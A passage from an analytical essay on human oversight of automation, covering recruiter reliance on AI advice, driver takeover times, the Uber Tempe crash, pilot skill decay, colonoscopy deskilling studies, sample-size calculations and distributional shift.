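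The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The share of correct yes-or-no decisions differed by only one percentage point between the two imperfect AIs, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). Recruiters with the worse AI scored higher on the measure that also counted confidence, at the edge of statistical significance (p between 0.05 and 0.06). Most of that advantage came from more experienced recruiters, who were readier to depart from the AI's advice. This helped with the worse AI and hurt with the perfect one. The paper also reports that recruiters learned to work better with the worse AI, but their advantage over recruiters without AI was about the same in the first and second halves of the main task. Their extra time per application fell from about 12 seconds to 8.

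Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson. The better AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, but recruiters using it were right only 74% of the time. He argues that they relied on the AI too little, and that the firm should take them out of simple prediction tasks like this one. He also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. Recruiters received slightly different descriptions of the two AIs ("very well" against "well", "a few mistakes" against "some mistakes"), so it is unclear whether they were responding to the numbers or the words. He is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

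The table also gives a rough estimate of how many errors people caught. If each departure from the AI reversed its yes or no, recruiters corrected about half of the better AI's errors and about 95% of the worse one's, but also reversed 22% and 31% of their correct recommendations, respectively. A fall from 95% to 50% would be the kind of drop in r that makes a better assistant more dangerous. But 95% is hard to believe for people who were right only 72% of the time on their own, so the measure of following the AI may not work this simply. The experiment is decent evidence that people put in less effort when the AI is better. It doesn't establish how many more failures they miss, and it covered only an hour's work, so it can't show what happens after months.

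### How quickly drivers take over

A driver may have only a few seconds in total, unlike a recruiter, who can spend another ten seconds on an application. With partial automation (level 2 on the scale set by SAE, an engineering body), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3, the driver may do other things until the car signals that he must take over.

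*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all in simulators. Takeover time was the interval between a request or critical event and the driver's first braking, steering or button press. It averaged 0.87 seconds in one experiment, where people braked after a conspicuous red stop sign appeared, and 19.8 seconds in another, where people saw a 60-second countdown.

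The second group took longer because they had a minute and used some of it. An earlier review of 25 studies, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, shows the same pattern. Drivers took over in 1.14 seconds on average when they had 3 seconds before the automation reached its limit, and in 3.04 seconds when they had 7. Takeover time therefore depends on both how fast drivers can act and how fast they think they need to.

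Drivers took over sooner in urgent situations, and when the request came as a sound or vibration and not only as a visual signal. They took longer if they had been holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect. Drivers were faster if they had already taken over in the same experiment, so the first takeover is the most informative for an evaluator. An average over repeated trials will underestimate how long a driver would take after a year in which the car worked perfectly.

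One earlier review concluded that less than 7 seconds was not enough for a fully distracted driver to take over, and another that 10 seconds seemed adequate. But an average takeover time well within the time allowed may still not be safe. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers can take much longer than average, and that collisions come from these outliers.

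Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. About 2% of drivers would then take longer than 7 seconds, and about 0.3% longer than 10. With 7 seconds available, the recovery probability could not exceed 98%, even if every driver who acted in time acted perfectly. That is below the 99% needed for the example assistant that failed on 1 task in 100 to match a practised person. Drivers don't always act perfectly, and the meta-analysis measured how soon they took over but not how well, as Martens and Zhang also note.

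### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the US accident investigators, gives the fullest account. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and one operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. When the crash happened, the operator was on the second loop of a test route and the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes.

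The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 45 mph and more than 100 metres away. It tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It kept changing its classification, and according to *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, each change reset the tracking, so the software did not detect that she was moving into the car's lane. Smart Cities Dive reported that the system identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

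By then the system could no longer avoid the crash with the braking Uber allowed. Uber's engineers had designed it not to brake hard just to soften an unavoidable crash, and relied on the operator to intervene. They also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever their system was driving. According to *Blind Spot*, the system alerted the operator about a second after it recognised the emergency, roughly 0.2 seconds before impact.

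The operator had been looking down towards her phone, at the bottom of the centre console. She was watching a video, according to Fortune (2019). She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The failure was silent for more than four seconds, so the operator could catch it only by watching the road. By the time the system announced a handover, it was too late to matter, since even the people who braked for a red stop sign needed 0.87 seconds on average. The operator began steering about a second after looking up, which is quick by the standards of the takeover studies. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It ruled out her experience, her knowledge of the system, fatigue and substance impairment as factors, which suggests that she had lost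 attention rather than skill.

The investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and called prolonged visual distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". This is reasonable, but one crash can't show how much of the distraction the automation caused. Drivers of ordinary cars look at phones too, and she had put hers in the console at the start of the trip. Measuring the automation's effect would require comparing how often the same operators looked away with the automation on and while driving by hand.

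The NTSB also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and too little protection against complacency. It listed Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing, as further factors. Fortune reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. A camera inside the car recorded the operator, but Uber rarely reviewed such recordings. A supervisor who watched a few hours of them might have seen the problem before anyone died. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. It also made Volvo's emergency braking available again while its own system was driving.

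### Partial automation on public roads

Ordinary drivers now do a version of that operator's job, with less training, whenever they use partial automation. It is difficult to measure whether partial automation reduces crashes. People use it mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, so a low crash rate with the system on may be due more to the road than to the system. Cars that offer partial automation also tend to have automatic emergency braking, better headlights and newer designs, and owners who pay for the feature may drive differently.

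The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, reported in July 2024 that studies of Nissan and BMW cars gave little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Emergency braking, by contrast, had a well-established benefit. It acts as a backup while the driver does the whole task, whereas partial automation does most of the driving and relies on the driver to catch its failures. The lack of a clear benefit from partial automation could mean that the errors it prevents and the failures drivers miss roughly cancel out, or that drivers use it too little to affect crash totals. It does not show that partial automation is harmful.

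Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive with sensors in the steering wheel or cameras that follow the head and eyes. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated the safeguards in 14 partial automation systems and found 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable. Some allowed drivers to look away or take their hands off the wheel for too long, and some gave reminders that were too weak. These ratings apply to the versions tested, and manufacturers can change the monitoring with a software update.

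Drivers also adapt to reminders. In another IIHS study from 2024, 14 volunteers drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. They learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but kept doing other things between warnings. A drop in warnings can therefore mean that drivers are paying more attention, or only that they have learned the timing.

### Staging failures and reading the logs

How often people accept the assistant's outputs is the easiest thing to log, but on its own it shows very little about whether they notice failures. Suppose an assistant is right in 99% of cases and its user accepts 99% of its outputs. The user may be rejecting exactly the outputs that are wrong, or he may be rejecting 1% at random and catching only one failure in a hundred. To tell which, the evaluator has to know which outputs were wrong, and so needs cases with known answers.

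For each staged failure, a useful log records when evidence of the failure first became available, when the person looked at it, when they acted and whether the action was right. It also records what else they were doing, how long they had been on watch and how long it had been since the assistant's last error. Time spent per case is also worth recording, because it differed between Dell'Acqua's groups when clicks did not. The evaluator should also count wrong interventions.

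During the test, the person should also do their usual other tasks, because detection looked excellent in the 1993 experiment when those tasks were removed. Failures should follow long runs of correct behaviour and occur both early and late in a shift. In some, the assistant should give wrong advice, and in others it should give no advice when it was needed. Real errors from the assistant's past are better than invented ones, which may be too obvious. The person must have enough information to catch each failure.

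For years, airport security software has inserted pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, and the screener learns only afterwards that a weapon was not there. A hospital could similarly plant known errors in AI-drafted reports, provided someone else catches any that the reviewer misses before they reach a patient.

When someone misses a staged failure, a few repeat tests with similar failures can narrow down the reason:

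- If detection recovers when the evaluator takes away the other tasks, complacency is the likely explanation.
- If it still falls with time on watch and recovers after a break, the problem is vigilance decline.
- If the person gets the case right once the assistant's recommendation is hidden, they were probably deferring to it.
- If they can't find the fault even after being told that there is one, attention is not the main problem, and the evaluator should test their skill or their familiarity with that kind of case.

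A camera can do part of this checking more easily. It would have shown the Tempe operator looking at her phone. But it can't show whether a driver who is watching the road understands what he sees or expects to have to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports a test-track experiment in which drivers supervised a highly reliable car for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag in their path, and the automated car did not respond. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it.

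Some of those drivers apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle, and a gaze tracker would have recorded them as attentive until they hit it. Driver monitoring can therefore detect that a person isn't watching, but testing whether someone who is watching will act requires a staged failure.

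## Checking whether the person has forgotten the skill

A person who has to take over when the assistant fails can notice the failure in time and still mishandle it because they have forgotten what to do. Forgetting is harder to see than inattention, since a pilot or doctor who has forgotten part of the job may look entirely competent until the assistant stops working. People forget more the longer they go without practice, so a test for forgetting has to record exactly which tasks the person stopped doing and for how long.

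### Which skills fade first

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on what happens to trained skills when people stop using them. The change in performance, d, was −0.01 standard deviations immediately after training and −1.4 after more than a year without use. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after that long does worse than about 92% of people did just after training.

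People lost less skill on physical tasks than on cognitive ones, which involve perception, problem-solving and decisions. They also lost less when researchers scored speed rather than accuracy, and less on natural tasks, such as typing or flying on instruments, than on artificial ones, such as laboratory mazes. Earlier experiments found that people retain continuous tasks, such as tracking a target, better than fixed sequences of separate steps, such as preflight checks. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a later meta-analysis, also found more decay for fixed sequences, for more mentally demanding tasks and after longer periods without use.

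This suggests that a person who has to take over when the assistant fails will probably remember how to steer for longer than they remember a rarely used emergency procedure. Steering is continuous and largely physical, while the procedure is a fixed sequence they have to recall, in which doing a step wrong can matter more than doing it slowly. Someone who takes back the controls smoothly may therefore seem better prepared than they are.

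The size of the loss is harder to generalize to working professionals. Laboratory studies supplied 88% of Arthur and colleagues' data, and people in those studies had usually learned the task only recently. Earlier reviews had found that overlearning, or practicing a task after one can already do it, was probably the most important protection against forgetting. An airline captain has overlearned the job far more than any laboratory volunteer has overlearned a task. The meta-analysis also covered only complete disuse and excluded studies in which people rehearsed the task mentally. A pilot who closely follows the autopilot's decisions may be doing a good deal of mental rehearsal.

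*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a newer meta-analysis of skills that involve movement, draws on 1,344 results from 457 reports. It criticises earlier reviews for relying on a modest number of studies, most of which tested people soon after training. Arthur and colleagues' estimate of the loss after more than a year is therefore probably their least reliable.

Arthur and colleagues measured smaller losses when people only had to recognise the right answer, and when the test conditions resembled the training. When a real assistant fails, the person who takes over has to identify the fault without a list of options. A multiple-choice quiz in the training room will therefore tend to understate how much skill that person has lost.

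### What pilots keep and what they lose

The classic study of forgetting among pilots, by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), fits this pattern. They trained pilots to proficiency in instrument flying, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls surprisingly well, but they had become significantly worse at tasks such as recalling procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations.

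Airline pilots today, by contrast, fly all the time, but automation does much of the work. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, including 623 in the past year. Each flew with different amounts of automation, next to a copilot who carried out routine requests but didn't give advice or point out problems.

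To test how well pilots flew by hand, the researchers compared three set-ups. In the first, the autopilot flew the aircraft. In the second, the pilot flew by hand but followed the flight director, a display that shows how to move the controls, while the autothrottle managed engine power. In the third, the pilot had only the basic instruments. The table shows how many of 48 assignments pilots missed while arriving at the airport. A miss meant straying more than 10 knots from the assigned speed, more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or far enough off course to exceed the course indicator's scale.

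| Missed assignments on arrival | Autopilot | By hand with flight director | By hand with basic instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Altitude | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |

The pilots made more errors when flying by hand, but the differences between the set-ups were not statistically significant. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all these aids off, and recent practice was not significantly associated with performance either. The largest problem came when pilots had to abandon a landing and climb away, where they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments with the flight director and autothrottle on, and only 2 of 32 with basic instruments. Pilots who had forgotten how to fly by hand should have done worst with the least help. Casner and colleagues suspected that the speed errors on arrival came from how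 the autothrottle works without the autopilot, or from how pilots understand it. This might also explain the errors in the climb.

The pilots then had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally follows the route for them. They used radio beacons, which all of them had learned to do in early training but none had practised recently. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, and 15 reached it. But the pilots missed 5 of 32 altitude assignments, by an average of 4,686 feet, compared with under 1,000 feet when they missed altitudes while flying the arrival by hand.

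Casner and colleagues also switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and introduced three faults in turn: a wrong heading, a wrong altitude, and a blocked air-pressure system that made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. The last fault was much like the one on Flight 447. Pilots had "more frequent and significant problems" with navigation and fault-finding than with hand-flying. They had trouble keeping track of their position, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

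About every two minutes, the researchers also asked pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20.0% of the time with the autopilot on, 11.7% when flying by hand with the flight director and 6.9% when flying by hand with basic instruments. Mind-wandering had no significant relationship with hand-flying errors, but mind-wandering while automation was flying was associated with performance on the cognitive tasks. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their cognitive skills if they stay actively engaged in supervising the automation.

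That is plausible, but a correlation among 16 people is weak evidence for it, and pilots whose minds wander may differ in other ways. The study shows which parts of the job these pilots now do badly, but it can't show how much skill any of them had lost, because it has no scores from before they moved to automated cockpits.

Hand control can also be forgotten. Casner and colleagues saw signs of some decline, and limits of 10 knots and 300 feet could easily hide a small one. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, recorded flight data from 57 Airbus pilots during a simulated approach and landing without the usual guidance. They chose pilots with contrasting levels of practice and training, and found that this made a significant difference. But practice and training varied together, so some of the weaker pilots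 may have learned less in the first place.

People in office jobs can also forget how to do cognitive work that a machine has been doing for them. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a study by information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The study covers only one group, but ten years of disuse is much closer to many professionals' situation than a few months in a laboratory.

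### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The most discussed recent evidence of deskilling from AI comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 136 doctors whose rates ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%. Each extra percentage point was associated with about a 3% lower risk of later cancer in their patients. AI systems help by drawing a box around suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

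*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. The study compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the system was introduced with those from the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

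*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study, planned in advance, that followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Before the study, six of the doctors had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. A polyp is any growth on the bowel lining, whether or not it is an adenoma.

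The table compares the Polish doctors with the experienced Norwegian ones. The odds ratio is the odds of finding something after AI divided by the odds before it, so 1 means no change.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 |
| AI during the final unassisted examinations | In use on other days | Withdrawn |
| What counted as a detection | Adenoma or cancer | Polyp of at least 5 mm |
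| Before AI | 28.4% of 795 | 28.3% of 1,075 |
| With AI | 25.3% of 734 | 26.7% of 1,088 |
| Without AI, after exposure | 22.4% of 648 | 27.2% of 1,045 |
| Odds ratio, after against before | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, and was 36.3% after the AI was removed. The increase from the first phase to the last may not reflect learning, because three doctors with low rates did very few examinations in the last phase. If every doctor had repeated his or her own first-phase rate, the group would have scored 35.8%. After accounting for which doctors did the examinations, Pedersen and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 1.03 (0.79–1.34), which is no clear change in either direction.

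The Polish figures also show why the baseline should be a practised person. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors had a detection rate of 28.4%. Afterwards, the same doctors' rate was 22.4% without the AI and 25.3% with it. Comparing only the two later rates would suggest that the AI helped. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that detection with the AI was worse than before its introduction, but it gives no sign that it was better either.

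### Whether the Polish doctors forgot anything

Patients in the later period of the Polish study were somewhat younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, is harder to account for. The centres used the free capacity to take patients off their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Patients from the waiting lists may have had different problems, and the reason for referral was not recorded in 37% of cases. The doctors may also have been busier, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether the doctors were rushing.

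Most of the decline came from two of the four centres, where the rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6% and from 29.4% to 21.0%. The other two started at 21.7% and 22.9% and fell by about 1 and 4 points. Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility of regression to the mean, in which a centre that does unusually well in one three-month period tends to do worse in the next. This could explain why the best centres fell furthest. It explains the fall across all four less convincingly, unless the whole group had an unusually good first period by chance.

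The Norwegian study has a related weakness. The experienced doctors saw fewer surveillance patients, who have a history of polyps or bowel cancer, in the final phase. Doctors found polyps in about half of these patients, so seeing fewer of them could account for part of the experienced doctors' one-point decline.

The studies also counted different things. Pedersen and colleagues left out polyps under 5 mm, where AI seems to help a lot. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which the gain from AI came mostly from adenomas smaller than 10 mm, including those of 5 mm or less. If doctors come to rely on the boxes mainly for tiny growths, they will miss mainly tiny growths without them, and the Norwegian measure would not detect this. The Polish data fit this to some extent, because the number of advanced adenomas per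 examination stayed about the same (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but these were rare, so the study could have missed a moderate change. If the missed growths were mainly tiny, the six-point fall would also be less dangerous for patients than the usual link between detection rates and cancer suggests.

The studies also differ in that the Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it when they were measured, while the Norwegian doctors had lost it completely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary and disappear once the AI has gone. Their study could have missed a short dip because it averaged over about 174 examinations per experienced doctor in the final phase. If detection had fallen by six points for the first 30 examinations and then recovered, the average would have dropped by only about one point. They saw a drop of about that size,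 though chance could explain it just as well.

I would expect real forgetting to look different from the Polish result.

Forgetting seems an unlikely explanation for the Polish doctors' decline. Doctors forget through lack of practice, and these doctors were still doing nearly half of their examinations without AI. They had also overlearned the skill over decades, yet the decline appeared within about three months. If AI were eroding the skill itself, doctors with more exposure to it should probably have lost more. But the Polish doctors averaged about 39 AI-assisted examinations each in the analysed data, while the experienced Norwegian doctors averaged 181 and showed no clear decline.

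Lapses of attention or effort fit better. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who over-rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. They cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support, and an eye-tracking study of colonoscopy by Troya and colleagues in which doctors moved their eyes less while using AI. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the AI to draw a box might keep searching that way when the AI is off. This would be a bad habit of attention, and he might still find the adenoma if someone told him to look for it.

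Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors with a reliable detection tool may practise detection less and focus more on other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall or judging which growths matter. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. This account is plausible, but they also say that the Polish study shows reallocation already happening, and the study did not measure whether the doctors did anything else better or more often.

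Longer exposure has not so far produced a clear decline. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after their hospital introduced AI, and the doctors' detection without AI held steady. Those who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster than before. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors can improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

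The two main studies may also disagree less than their main results suggest. Their confidence intervals overlap between odds ratios of 0.76 and 0.89. An odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the Norwegian data are compatible with a decline of about five points. The Polish data are compatible with a decline of less than two. A difference this large between the two odds ratios would occur by chance about 7% of the time (z ≈ 1.8). This comparison is rough because the studies used different measures and only one adjusted for age and sex.

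Sánchez classes the evidence for lost skill as a "signal", meaning it rests on a single study or on designs open to confounding. In a reply printed alongside van de Sande and colleagues' letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their Polish study as "hypothesis-generating". That seems right, because the study is some evidence that doctors find adenomas less often without AI while they still use it on other days, but weak evidence that they have forgotten how to find them.

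A hospital needs to know why detection has fallen, because a doctor who has stopped searching carefully needs a different remedy from one who can no longer recognise a flat adenoma. A trial could distinguish these causes by withdrawing AI after different lengths of exposure and tracking detection from the first unassisted examination onwards. Only forgetting should get worse with longer exposure, while a lapse of attention should shrink quickly once doctors know that the AI is not coming back.

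### How many cases it takes to see a decline

A hospital might hope to skip the trial and look at each doctor's own record. The difficulty is that a detection rate depends heavily on which patients happen to come in. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the number of examinations needed in each period is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

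where p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates before and after. With p₁ = 0.284 and p₂ = 0.224, the top of the fraction is 7.84 × 0.377 and the bottom is 0.0036, so n is about 820. A doctor who does ten unassisted colonoscopies a week would need more than a year and a half to collect that many for each period. By then the patients, the equipment and the doctor's own experience may all have changed.

The Polish doctors averaged about 42 unassisted examinations before AI and 34 after it. With so few examinations, a doctor whose ability hadn't changed would still show a fall of six percentage points or more more than a quarter of the time. The finding that most of the 19 doctors declined is therefore weaker evidence of lost skill than it seems, and Budzyń and colleagues advise caution about it. Even with 200 examinations in each period, a real six-point fall would reach statistical significance only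 about 28% of the time. A larger fall is easier to detect, and detecting a fall by half, from 28.4% to 14.2%, takes only about 127 examinations in each period.

Combining doctors' results makes a change in their average easier to detect, but it doesn't show whether a particular doctor got worse. By the same formula, and treating the examinations as independent, the data from the six experienced Norwegian doctors gave a nearly 90% chance of detecting a six-point fall in their average, but only about a one in three chance of detecting a three-point fall. An average can also hide individual changes in opposite directions. Three of the six doctors had higher rates after AI than before it and three had lower ones, including one who went from 36.1% to 28.5% over more than 200 examinations in each phase. That fall could be chance, or the doctor could really have got worse.

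Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI as separate indicators. This is useful for a department as a whole, but it requires doctors to do some work unassisted. If the AI is on for every patient, the hospital's records won't show how its doctors would do without it.

Testing doctors on cases with known answers is much more efficient than tracking their detection rate in ordinary practice, where many patients have no adenoma to find. If a doctor initially finds an adenoma in 75% of the patients who have one, a fall in his overall detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4% would correspond to a fall from 75% to about 59% among those patients. Detecting that fall takes about 135 known cases in each test, compared with 820 patients in ordinary practice. The doctor could watch recorded examinations with the AI off. This would test whether he still recognises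 an adenoma, but not whether he still moves the camera carefully enough to bring one into view.

A graded score can reduce the number further, because it records how far someone was from the right answer as well as whether he was wrong. If people who had stopped practising for a year lost 1.4 standard deviations, as in Arthur and colleagues' meta-analysis, a comparison with about ten people in each group would usually reveal it. Detecting a loss of half a standard deviation would take about 63 people in each group. An evaluator with a simulator can therefore detect serious forgetting with a few dozen fallbacks, but may never be able to confirm a small decline in one experienced person.

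## Checking whether the person can handle the cases the assistant leaves

An evaluator who tests people only on ordinary tasks will miss distributional shift, the difference between the cases they practised on and the cases the assistant leaves to them. A driver can pass a normal road test every year without showing what he would do if he had to take over on ice at 70 mph.

### Three ways the cases can change

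An assistant may keep the easy cases and return the hard ones, and some designers build in something close to this on purpose. Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction*, describe a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that the user steers with a joystick. The arm records how the user does everyday tasks, such as opening the fridge. It takes over more of the work when the user's movements resemble something in its records, and returns control when they don't, because it has no basis for helping with a task it hasn't recorded. As a result, the user practises mostly on tasks that are new to the arm. Those tasks aren't always hard for the user, who may find it easy to reach for a cup that isn't in the arm's records, so an evaluator should check which cases the assistant actually returns.

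An assistant may also hand over control in a situation the person would not have entered. A driver slows down as fog thickens, but an automated car might hold its speed until its cameras can no longer detect the lane. The driver would then take over at 70 mph in fog he would have entered at 40. He may have driven in fog for years, but never that fast. A real example is the spiralling dive that the 747SP's autopilot left to its crew.

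Finally, a person who learned to act with the assistant's corrections may have to act without them. Jonnavittula and Losey's robot arm moves at a weighted average of two commands, a = βa_R + (1 − β)a_H, where a_R is the robot's command, a_H is the person's, and β is the robot's share of control. Suppose the arm should move straight ahead, but the user's command drifts 10 cm per second to the left. If the robot's command is correct and β is 0.8, the arm drifts by only 2 cm per second, and the user may see no reason to change his habit. If the robot then hands back control, β falls to zero and the same habit makes the arm drift by the full 10 cm per second, although he has forgotten nothing. Their paper is about how well the robot learns to help, so this effect on the user is an inference from the formula.

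An evaluator can test for these problems separately:

- If the assistant returns hard cases, the evaluator can give the person a sample of the cases it has returned.
- If it hands over mid-situation, the simulator run should begin from a recorded handover, with the same speed, position and time remaining.
- If it corrects the person's actions, the evaluator can switch off the corrections on tasks the person does every day. An immediate drop, after only a short time with the assistant, points to dependence on the corrections and not to forgetting.

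### When a higher error rate is not lost skill

A person's error rate can rise sharply after an assistant arrives even if he is as skilled as before. In an invented example, he does 1,000 tasks, 950 easy and 50 hard, and gets 1% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones wrong. That makes 9.5 + 5 = 14.5 errors, or 1.45% overall. If an assistant then takes all the easy tasks, his error rate rises to 10%, and it would be higher still if he also lost some skill at the hard ones.

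| | Before the assistant | After, same skill | After, some skill lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on 950 easy tasks | 9.5 (1%) | Assistant does them | Assistant does them |
| Errors on 50 hard tasks | 5 (10%) | 5 (10%) | 8 (16%) |
| Person's measured error rate | 1.45% | 10% | 16% |

His measured error rate rises almost sevenfold, from 1.45% to 10%, even though he has lost no skill. In the last column it rises by 14.55 percentage points, only 6 of which come from lost skill. A manager who looked only at the overall rate would badly overestimate the decline in his skill and might send him for retraining he doesn't need.

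The work as a whole may still have become safer. If the assistant makes no errors on the easy tasks, he would have to get 29% of the hard ones wrong before total errors returned to 14.5 per 1,000 tasks.

A change in the mix of cases can also hide a loss of skill. Suppose the assistant took the 50 hard tasks and left him the easy ones, and his error rate on the easy ones rose from 1% to 1.4%. His overall error rate would fall slightly, from 1.45% to 1.4%, even though he was making 40% more errors per easy task.

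To compare similar cases, an evaluator can run the assistant on records from before it was introduced and identify the cases it would have left to the person. The person's past error rate on those cases is the baseline for their error rate on the cases the assistant leaves now. This is better than asking experts to sort old cases into easy and hard, because experts who know the outcome may call a case hard just because somebody got it wrong. The method requires reliable records of what the person decided and what the right answer was. The evaluator also has to repeat this when the supplier updates the assistant, since the new version may leave different cases.

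Even a fair comparison can need a lot of data. By the usual sample-size formula, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 16% requires about 490 hard cases in each period. If only 1 task in 20 is hard, finding that many means reviewing about 9,800 tasks from before the assistant was introduced. Those older records also can't show how well people take over partway through a situation, because people working alone handled each situation from the start.

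In an outage, the person gets the whole job back, so the evaluator needs his error rate on the original mix of tasks. If a test shows that he now gets 2% of easy tasks and 16% of hard ones wrong, he would make 19 + 8 = 27 errors in 1,000 tasks, or 2.7%. That is nearly double the original 1.45% but far below the 16% in his current records.

### Small errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

In these examples, an error on one task doesn't affect the next. But in flying and driving, each action changes the situation in which the person has to choose the next one. Researchers have studied this problem mathematically in imitation learning, where a program watches an expert and learns to choose the action the expert would have chosen. The program sees only the situations the expert gets into, so if the expert always keeps the car in the middle of the lane, the program never sees what to do at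 the edge.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the harm this can do. Suppose a learner picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, and the task has T steps, each with a penalty of at most 1. The learner's expected total penalty can then exceed the expert's by as much as εT². The learner could first go wrong at any of the T steps, with a probability of about ε at each, and may then keep going wrong for up to T more steps. The bound is tight, so in some tasks the extra penalty does grow with the square of T.

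If the learner recovers immediately from each error, it makes only about εT errors. The table compares the two for ε = 0.001, with a middle column for a learner that never recovers from its first error.

| Steps (T) | Immediate recovery (εT) | No recovery after the first error | Upper limit (εT²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |

The learner that never recovers makes about 49 times as many errors over 100 steps as the one that always recovers, though both are right 99.9% of the time in the situations the expert encounters. Both would score the same on a test that used only those situations. Doubling the length of the task doubles the errors of the learner that always recovers and nearly quadruples those of the learner that never does.

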